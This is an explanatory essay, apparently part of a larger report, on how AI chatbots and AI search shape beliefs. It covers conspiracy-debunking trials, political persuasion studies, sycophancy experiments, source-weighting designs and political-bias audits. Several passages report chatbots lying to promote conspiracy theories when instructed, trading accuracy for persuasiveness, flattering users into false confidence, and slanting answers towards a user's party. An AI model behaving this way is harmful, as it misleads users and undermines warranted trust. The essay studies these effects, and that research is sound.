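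In 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues posted corrected data on 2,044 believers, which showed the same reduction in belief of about 20%. Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

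Later experiments have also found reductions in belief, though several share authors with the original. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) extended the method to some very old theories. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations that fact-checked a person's own claim reduced belief more than an unrelated chat or a bare statement that the claim was wrong. It made no significant difference whether the chatbot tailored its arguments to the person's information or to their values.

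The method can also work on new theories, for which a web search may run into a data void. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that such conversations reduced belief in emerging theories. But the facts may be unsettled so soon after an event, and a confident correction could turn out to be wrong.

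### Which parts of the conversation matter

Unlike an ordinary fact-check, a conversation with a chatbot is long, polite and personal, and it is with a machine that people may consider neutral. To find out which of these features matter, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed them one at a time in *Just the Facts*. All participants were Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, and they rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and immediately after the conversation.

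| Version of the conversation | People | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| **Study 1 (GPT-4)** | | |
| Standard conversation | 333 | 10.9 |
| People told that the AI will try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate with the AI | 131 | 11.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 137 | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |
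| **Study 2 (GPT-5.2)** | | |
| Standard conversation | 336 | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 364 | 11.8 |
| Conversation on an unrelated subject | 203 | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Smaller differences could have gone unnoticed, because no comparison in study 1 could reliably detect a gap smaller than 6 or 7 points. The chatbot without facts also told many more stories and appealed more to empathy, which may explain part of the weaker effect.

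A single message produced an estimated 79% of the effect, so most of the benefit doesn't require a conversation. Costello and colleagues suggest that people could do as well as chatbots if they had comparable evidence. But few people know enough to answer whichever theory someone names.

The effect also does not depend on people deferring to a machine. In data pooled from three experiments, people with little trust in AI still changed their beliefs by about 11 points more than the control group. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the method works even when people think they are talking to a human, and *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* reports that the AI label, if anything, weakens the effect. But perceived bias does reduce persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models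 reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT corrected misconceptions about economics less successfully when people had reason to think it politically biased.

Participants chose their own theories, so a fall in belief is a gain in accuracy only if the theory is false, as most popular ones are. Even when the theory is false, many people remain badly wrong. In study 2, the standard conversation reduced average confidence from 80.5% to 65.9%. Someone whose confidence in a false theory fell by the same amount, from the same starting point, would improve her Brier score from 0.65 to 0.43, but she would score better by saying 50%. Among participants who initially leaned towards believing their theory, 23% ended up leaning against it, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

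### Both sides or good evidence

In all of these conversations, the chatbot argued only against the theory, to someone who already knew the arguments for it. People who said they had already heard many counterarguments changed their beliefs about as much as those who had not, whereas people who had found earlier counterarguments weak changed less. This suggests that the quality and relevance of the evidence mattered more than hearing the opposing side for the first time. The experiments did not include a chatbot that presented both sides fairly, so they can't show whether that would have worked as well.

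Persuasive evidence also doesn't have to be true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Several models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards than those who heard the case against it.

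The truth had some advantages. Very large changes in belief came more often from arguments against the conspiracy theories than from arguments for them, and a later correction could reverse the effect of the arguments for them. Telling the model to provide only accurate information also made it far worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. As in Milgrom and Roberts' model, the outcome depends heavily on whether advocates can forge evidence. A chatbot limited to accurate statements has much less evidence to offer for a false theory, and users didn't provide the same protection by spotting falsehoods themselves.

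### Persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of political persuasion by chatbot. It tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants in the UK. Each model tried to persuade participants of a given position in a conversation of about nine minutes, while a control group had no such conversation. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale. The researchers used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

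Chatbots told to provide plenty of facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told just to be as persuasive as possible. Giving them personal information so they could tailor arguments to each individual, which many people worry about, had a smaller effect, adding less than one point.

The models that gave more facts also made more mistakes. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In two open models, one small and one large, a system trained to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies raised persuasiveness by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

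The table compares the average condition with the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions. The last two rows are calculated from the two above them.

| Per conversation | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Claims that could be checked | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
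| Accurate claims | 4.7 | 15.5 |
| Inaccurate claims | 0.9 | 6.6 |

In the most persuasive conditions, people read about three times as many accurate claims and seven times as many inaccurate ones. Whether this left them better or worse informed depends on which claims they believed, but Hackenburg and colleagues measured only their political opinions. The trade-off therefore concerns only the accuracy of what the chatbots wrote.

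These chatbots don't seem to need falsehoods to be persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 20 or more factual claims in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones. If so, a system that could look up enough relevant facts might be both persuasive and accurate.

Results from newer models suggest that the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy varies a good deal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. On British policy questions, the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters who had prepared in advance. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were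 far less accurate.

The AI systems' advantage appears to come from how much they said. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one system to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

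These changes of opinion fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the effect of the AI systems fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, compared with a control group that had chatted about something non-political. The effects of the original conspiracy dialogues seem to have lasted better, at least over two months, perhaps because people hear fewer new arguments about an old conspiracy theory than about government policy.

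Warning people might offer some protection against persuasion by chatbots. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade makes it less persuasive. The warning in *Just the Facts* had no detectable effect, but that experiment could have missed a modest one. If warnings do work, they would also make chatbots less effective at correcting false beliefs.

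### Chatbots that agree with the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to support what the user already thinks. In a second trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to support users' existing beliefs, argue for a randomly chosen view or behave as usual. Neither of the first two instructions measurably changed how much people learned about true and false claims. Perhaps people looking up facts express few opinions for a chatbot to agree with, or perhaps GPT-4o supplied the same facts in a more flattering tone.

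A chatbot's agreement does more harm when it determines which evidence people see. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people used a chatbot to help them discover a hidden rule about numbers. Suppose the rule is "any rising numbers" and a user guesses "consecutive even numbers". A chatbot that chooses examples to fit her guess will offer 10, 12, 14 and then 20, 22, 24. Every example fits both rules, so she grows more confident and never finds her mistake. A random example of the real rule, such as 3, 8, 41, would show her that her guess was wrong.

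An ordinary chatbot with no special instructions did about as badly as one told to confirm users' guesses. Both made people less likely to discover the rule than random examples did. The 105 people who used the ordinary chatbot became 5.4 points more confident between the first and third rounds, although the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points. A fair sample of the evidence helped the comparison group, even though no one argued against them.

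*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared more and less sycophantic chatbots as aids for beginners solving problems. Beginners who used the less sycophantic chatbot corrected or gave up more of their wrong beliefs. The statistical test treated 576 pairs of answers as independent, but each person gave many answers, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.005 suggests. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Steve Rathje and colleagues, who concluded that sycophantic AI makes people overconfident and their political attitudes more extreme.

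Knowing about sycophancy may not be enough to prevent this. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who follows Bayes' rule and knows that the chatbot may be flattering her, but not how much. If it agrees with everything, she soon notices and discounts what it tells her, but if it flatters her less often, she can still become confident in something false. This is consistent with Blackwell's result, which holds only on average. The simulations show that such a spiral is possible, but they don't show how often it happens to real users.

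### What people ask AI about politics

Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after the July 2024 general election, and 9% named chatbots among their recent sources of political news. In answer to a different question, 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters, said they had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs.

Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to classify 4.3 million chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025. About 3.9% touched on politics, broadly defined to include courts, benefits and official forms. In these, users mostly wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and seldom stated an opinion. The conversations come from public datasets, and users either agreed to contribute them or chose to share links to them, so more sensitive political conversations may be missing.

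By this standard, the trials that compared chatbots with search are fairly realistic, since people used the chatbots to find information. But the researchers chose the topics and paid people to spend several minutes on each. On their own, people may ask one question and move on. Most also write fairly simple prompts. In Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025), *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, 937 American adults researched an assigned issue with ChatGPT, and only 19.1% used any recognised technique for getting better answers, such as asking it to adopt a particular role.

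The experiments on persuasion and conspiracy theories are further from ordinary use. Few people choose to spend ten minutes with a chatbot that is trying to change their minds, just as few of the Beijing students read foreign news until someone paid them. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory would have to describe it to a chatbot and then stay to hear it criticised. She might more naturally ask for evidence that supports it, and the effect on her belief would then depend on whether the chatbot corrected her or simply gave her what she asked for.

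Zu found that after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Trump, Americans were hardly more likely to talk to chatbots about politics, but those who did expressed more opinions, stronger feelings and more extreme views. Conversations outside the United States showed no such change. Sycophancy may therefore influence political beliefs more just after an election than it does on average over the year, because more users are giving the chatbot an opinion to agree with.

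## Design choices for an AI that selects and summarises sources

A company that runs AI search decides for all its users how to handle sources that disagree. Suppose someone asks whether a supplement improves memory, and the system finds ten pages. Nine repeat one press release saying that it does. The tenth is a systematic review, which pools every study that meets criteria set in advance, and it concludes that the supplement doesn't work. Suppose also that press releases like this one are right 60% of the time, that reviews like this one are right 90% of the time, and that before reading any of the pages the system considers both answers equally likely.

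| How the system combines the pages | Probability that the supplement works | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Counts pages, nine to one | 90% | 0.70 |
| Treats all ten pages as independent | 81% | 0.57 |
| Gives the two sides equal weight | 50% | 0.25 |
| Treats the nine pages as one source | 14% | 0.12 |

The last row is correct if the nine pages add nothing to the press release. By the odds formula, the press release multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 and the review divides them by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, which leaves odds of 1 to 6. If the nine pages were independent, they would together multiply the odds by 1.5⁹, or about 38, and outweigh the review.

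Equal weighting creates false balance here, but it reduces accuracy much less than counting pages does (a lower Brier score is better). A designer whose system can't recognise copies might reasonably prefer equal weighting, although it discards most of what the review found.

### How far to broaden a search

The system may never find the review. If the user types "memory supplement benefits" and the review calls the supplement by its chemical name, the search may return only the nine pages. Even a system that recognises them as copies will then put the probability at 60%.

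A designer can have the system search only for the user's exact words, or have it run extra searches, with or without telling the user. In the experiments on ageing, people found broader results about as useful as narrow ones. The main drawback of broader searches is that they can introduce some users to falsehoods, such as the rumour that Barack Obama was born outside the United States.

The system can reduce that drawback because it doesn't have to show everything it reads. It can search for evidence against the supplement and for the ingredient's other names, then leave out whatever is worthless. One line is enough to tell the user about the extra searches, and it lets her see what her own search phrase would have missed.

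### How to weight reliability

A system could treat every page alike, use ratings of whole websites, or rank kinds of evidence, with a systematic review above a single trial and a trial above a press release. Site ratings are probably worth having, since people who saw only highly rated sites while checking false stories were no more likely to believe the stories. But a site's rating is an average, so a highly rated newspaper can still print a poor health story, and a new local site has no record to rate.

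The table shows how the correct answer to the supplement question changes with the true reliability of the sources. The last column shows what a system would conclude if it knew how reliable the sources were but mistook the copies for independent reports.

| Review is right | Press release is right | Nine pages as one source | Nine pages as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 14% | 81% |
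| 80% | 60% | 27% | 91% |
| 70% | 60% | 39% | 94% |
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 96% |
| 90% | 80% | 31% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 40% | 7% | 0.3% |

A system that rates the review as 90% reliable when the true figure is 70% will give the claim a 14% probability instead of 39%. That is much too low, but the system still correctly treats the claim as probably false. Miscounting the copies makes the claim look probably true. In the last row, the press release is wrong more often than right, so it is evidence against its own claim, and counting it nine times makes the claim look almost impossible.

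The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one in five memory supplements works, the system should start with a 20% chance that this one works and finish at 4%. The two sides may also share evidence. If the review already included the trial behind the press release, the press release adds no evidence, and a system that starts from even odds should finish at 10%.

### Who sets the ratings

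An AI company can rate sources itself, which is quick, but it may have commercial deals with some of the publishers it rates. An outside firm such as NewsGuard avoids that conflict but may have its own slant. Professional raters and language models could overtrust outlets that share their bias, as readers do in the model by Gentzkow and colleagues.

A partial remedy is to score sources on claims that were disputed when the sources published them and have since been settled. This is slow and covers only questions that get settled.

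Another approach is to require agreement between people who usually disagree. Community Notes, on the social network X, works this way. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. In simplified form, X's software explains each rating as

overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

Community Notes, on X, estimates people's leanings from their past ratings, without asking which party they support. A note that appeals to only one camp gets a high score for leaning instead of helpfulness. X shows a note to everyone only if its helpfulness score is high enough.

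Suppose 80 of 100 raters are on the left and 20 are on the right. Everyone on the left and 20% of those on the right approve of Note A, which gives it 84% approval overall. Note B has 70% approval on each side. A simple vote would choose A, but the Community Notes method would favour B because it scores A at roughly the average of the two sides' approval rates, 60%.

Agreement across camps is useful evidence because, as with independent sources, the two camps are less likely to share a mistake. Both camps can still believe the same falsehood, though, and a true note that one camp dislikes may never appear, since most proposed notes don't. Waiting for enough ratings also takes time, which is a serious drawback during a data void. For the supplement, which has no obvious political camps, expertise in reading trials would probably help more than a balanced group of raters.

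### How to detect copies

Comparing the wording of pages catches those that paste in the press release but misses those that paraphrase it, which a language model can do in seconds. Tracing names, figures and links back to their origin catches more copies, but may merge reports that should be weighted separately. If two of the nine outlets had checked the claim independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, the correct probability that the claim is true would be 27%. Six independent reports would outweigh the review.

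Some evidence suggests that copy detection is worth the effort. Schuster's method made language models much less sensitive to repetition, and a simple hint stopped most double counting in the experiment with four computers. If nine pages come from one press release, the system should tell the user this instead of silently deleting eight of them, so that she can check whether it grouped them correctly.

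### When to state a conclusion

Many questions involve both facts and values. Whether public health insurance should pay for the supplement depends partly on whether it works, which is a factual question, and partly on how people weigh cost, choice and the needs of other patients. A system can answer such questions in parts, giving a conclusion on the facts and a range of views on the rest.

On factual questions, a system can always give a conclusion, give one only above some level of confidence, or only present the evidence. If it only ever presented the evidence, users would often be left near the 50% row of the first table. A conclusion probably serves people at least as well as two opposed cases if the system is right more than about 70% of the time, the break-even point from the COVID-19 debates. But people often follow a confident adviser even when it is wrong, so a sensible threshold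 would depend on the system's record on similar questions. A good record on capital cities is little evidence that the system is accurate about supplements.

For disputed values, researchers have proposed Overton pluralism, which means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political positions that a society treats as acceptable at a given time. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out two measures:

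coverage = views in both the answer and the reference set ÷ views in the reference set

validity = views in both the answer and the reference set ÷ views in the answer

The reference set contains the views that people support or regard as defensible. If the set has five views on paying for the supplement, and an answer gives four views, three of which are in the set, its coverage is 60% (three of five) and its validity is 75% (three of four). An answer that listed every imaginable view would have full coverage but poor validity.

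Someone has to choose the reference set of views, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* advises checking who supplied and validated them. It also suggests letting the set vary between groups, since a view that seems reasonable in one group may not in another. Someone must also decide whether "it costs too much" and "the money would do more good elsewhere" are one view or two. These formulas count views without weighting them, so a view held by 2% of people counts as much as one held by 60%. That is tolerable for values, but for facts it would give a popular myth a place beside the evidence against it.

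### How to show disagreement and confidence

The system could write one paragraph that hides the disagreement, list arguments for and against, or say which answer the evidence supports and why some pages differ. For the supplement, the last option might read: "Probably not. A systematic review found no benefit. Nine pages say it works, but they all repeat one press release." Readers of false-balance articles did better when given this kind of statement about the weight of evidence. It is longer than a bare answer, and it can mislead if the system misjudges the evidence.

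Adding a number such as 14% would help users who know how to use it. But the number looks more exact than the reliability ratings it is based on, and plausible changes to those ratings moved it between 7% and 50%. A range, or the word "probably", may be less misleading. To justify either, the company would have to check how often the answers it labels "probably" turn out to be right.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, sets the goal that people's trust in AI should depend on whether it is warranted. Users can't easily judge this alone, since people who got no feedback couldn't tell an adviser who was always right from one who was always wrong. Publishing a system's error rates by subject would give users some evidence for deciding when to trust it.

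The layout of the sources matters too, though it is less clear how. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) asked 394 Americans to research a disputed question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and write a short essay. Everyone used a chatbot that searched the web and showed its sources in one of four ways or not at all.

| Where the sources appeared | Average hovers over sources | Average clicks on sources |
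|---|---|---|
| In a list that users had to open | 3.8 | 0.85 |
| In a card that appeared when users hovered over a citation | 5.2 | 0.32 |
| In full below each answer | 26.7 | under 0.85 |
| In a sidebar next to the matching text | 24.0 | under 0.85 |

People hovered over sources far more when the sources were visible, though some of this may have been the cursor passing over cards that filled much of the screen. Most people never clicked through to a source under any design. The hover cards may have reduced clicking by showing people enough to satisfy them.

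When answers had few citations, people who saw sources below the answers or in a sidebar reported learning less than people who saw no sources. The published estimates imply that this difference reverses at roughly 25 citations. The sidebar also increased agreement with the position under discussion, so He and Liu think it may make answers more persuasive.

That last result is weak evidence. It is the estimated effect in a conversation with no citations, when a sidebar would have nothing to show. It is also one of 72 estimates in the published tables, and three or four of those would look significant by chance. The experiment recorded what people thought they had learned but didn't test what they knew, so it can't establish which layout makes beliefs more accurate. It does suggest that designers shouldn't rely on links to make people check sources.

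### Whether to adapt to the user

Some adaptation to the user is useful. When an AI summarises the evidence on a memory supplement, a user who takes blood thinners may need a warning that others don't, and a biochemist may want a more technical explanation. But the AI should give every user the same probability that the supplement improves memory. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* similarly says that the company's settings for tone and style don't change the facts.

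Emphasis can still change. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from an audit with 160 American ChatGPT users in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections. Each asked the same election questions in their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to 3 (favours Republicans) without knowing whether it used the memory.

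With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. When asked for voting advice, it recommended a vote in only 2 of 576 answers, and its sources and tone hardly differed. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, as it did in the earlier test with three imaginary users.

Asking each question twice in both settings was a good design because it separated the effect of memory from ordinary variation between answers. The shift is small, about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale by one of their measures. It would hardly matter in a single answer, but users can't see it happening, and it moves Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. A company could therefore turn memory off by default for political questions with little downside, though the AI would lose relevant details, such as which state a user votes in.

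### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies publish rules on political even-handedness. OpenAI's are part of its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. Under the heading "Seek the truth together", models are told not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda. Users and developers can override most of the Model Spec's guidelines, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. In an earlier version listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, users could change the rule to assume an objective point of view.

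Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on political questions, stay factually accurate and avoid volunteering political opinions. Claude should present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". It can therefore state a settled fact plainly, but someone still has to judge whether a consensus exists. Businesses that build products on Claude can change these defaults, so Anthropic's rules don't guarantee a neutral answer in those products.

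OpenAI and Anthropic test their models for political bias in different ways. The table compares *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) with *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025). Both companies have since released newer models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | About 500, covering 100 topics from five political angles | 1,350 pairs of opposed requests on 150 topics |
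| What counts as bias | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side, refusing without good reason | Giving one side's request a less thorough or helpful answer |
| Main grader | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Results | At worst 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, where 0 is no bias and 1 is extreme. About 30% lower for GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude 94% to 95%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66%, where higher is better |

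OpenAI treats five behaviours as a working definition of bias in ChatGPT. The news article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* objects that OpenAI never defines bias and mostly tests how ChatGPT behaves. The stronger objection is that an answer can avoid all five behaviours and still be false.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show political bias, but most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics. If about 3.9% are political, the share Zu found in public chatbot conversations, then fewer than about one in 400 political answers show bias. That is still low, although a strict audit of emphasis might find more.

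In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, which pairs requests for opposite essays, two equally good one-sided essays count as even-handed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, but only 35% of its answers acknowledged opposing views. A one-sided answer may be fine for someone who asked for an essay, but the test would be a poor standard for AI search, because each user sees only one answer of the pair. Equal effort on both sides also doesn't show that either answer is accurate.

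Even-handedness scores are also approaching 100%. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) reports a score of 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without special instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, partly because the newer model handled requests for funny political stories more fairly. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that Anthropic scored its later 5.5 models at 99%. AI graders agreed with one another on 92% to 94% of the 2025 answers, while human graders in a similar test agreed only 85% of the time, so a score of 99% partly reflects one grader's idea of fairness.

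Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study in which outside researchers told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92%. OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

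By contrast, Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that 148,000 texts by six models favoured no single Swedish party. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, while Grok's stood out on migration, crime and gender. These results are compatible because a model can write balanced texts when asked for ordinary help and still lean heavily when users forbid it to hedge, which few do.

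None of the company tests scores the choice of sources. OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms, but not how good or varied the pages were. The forced-choice study did look at sources, and found something that a test of only the final wording would miss. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in Grok's results for 39% of its answers, alongside nonpartisan sites.

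### US federal requirements

A July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", set neutrality rules for the language models the US government buys. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out how agencies should apply the order. The memorandum's first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

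Agencies must write both principles into new contracts, and can end a contract if a vendor refuses to fix violations. Vendors must supply a usage policy, a summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, or for the instructions that tell a model how to respond when information conflicts. The Department of Energy (2026) has issued guidance on applying the memorandum to its own purchases. The requirements don't cover national security systems or what companies sell to the public, and they expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

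Asking vendors how their models handle contradictory information is a good idea, and AI search companies could give the public the same information. But the memorandum sets no test or pass mark, so each agency has to decide what counts as ideological. The order's title also names only one side's ideology, which may lead vendors to worry more about one kind of bias than the other. A ban on intentional slant doesn't cover unintentional bias from training data. The two principles can also conflict when the evidence favours one party's claim, since a truthful answer may then look partisan, and the memorandum doesn't specify which principle takes priority.

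### When millions share one system's error

A person who gets a wrong answer from a friend can ask someone else, but that works less well if everyone consults the same AI system. Similarly, one reason Anthropic gives for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own is that its errors can be duplicated across conversations and be harder to correct.

A person who uses a system that is right 90% of the time is more likely to be right than one who uses a source that is right 80% of the time. But if three people each use a different 80% source and go with the majority answer, they will be right 89.6% of the time, provided their sources err independently. Five such people would be right 94% of the time. People who all use the same 90% system stay at 90% however many of them compare answers, because they share its errors.

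A more accurate system can make each user better informed and still weaken the public discussion that catches mistakes. That discussion, which was Mill's main concern, depends on people making different errors. Today's AI search systems cite quite different pages, which offers some protection, but this protection would shrink if they all adopted the same reliability ratings, even good ones. Websites that republish AI answers are a further danger, because another system may count those pages as independent evidence.

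Central control can make errors easier to correct. Few people who read a false story ever see the fact-check, but an AI company could send a correction to exactly the users who received the wrong answer about the supplement. To do so, it would have to keep a record of what it told each user, which some people would rather it didn't. By admitting the error, it might also lose some of those users' trust, as the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation did when it retracted its story.
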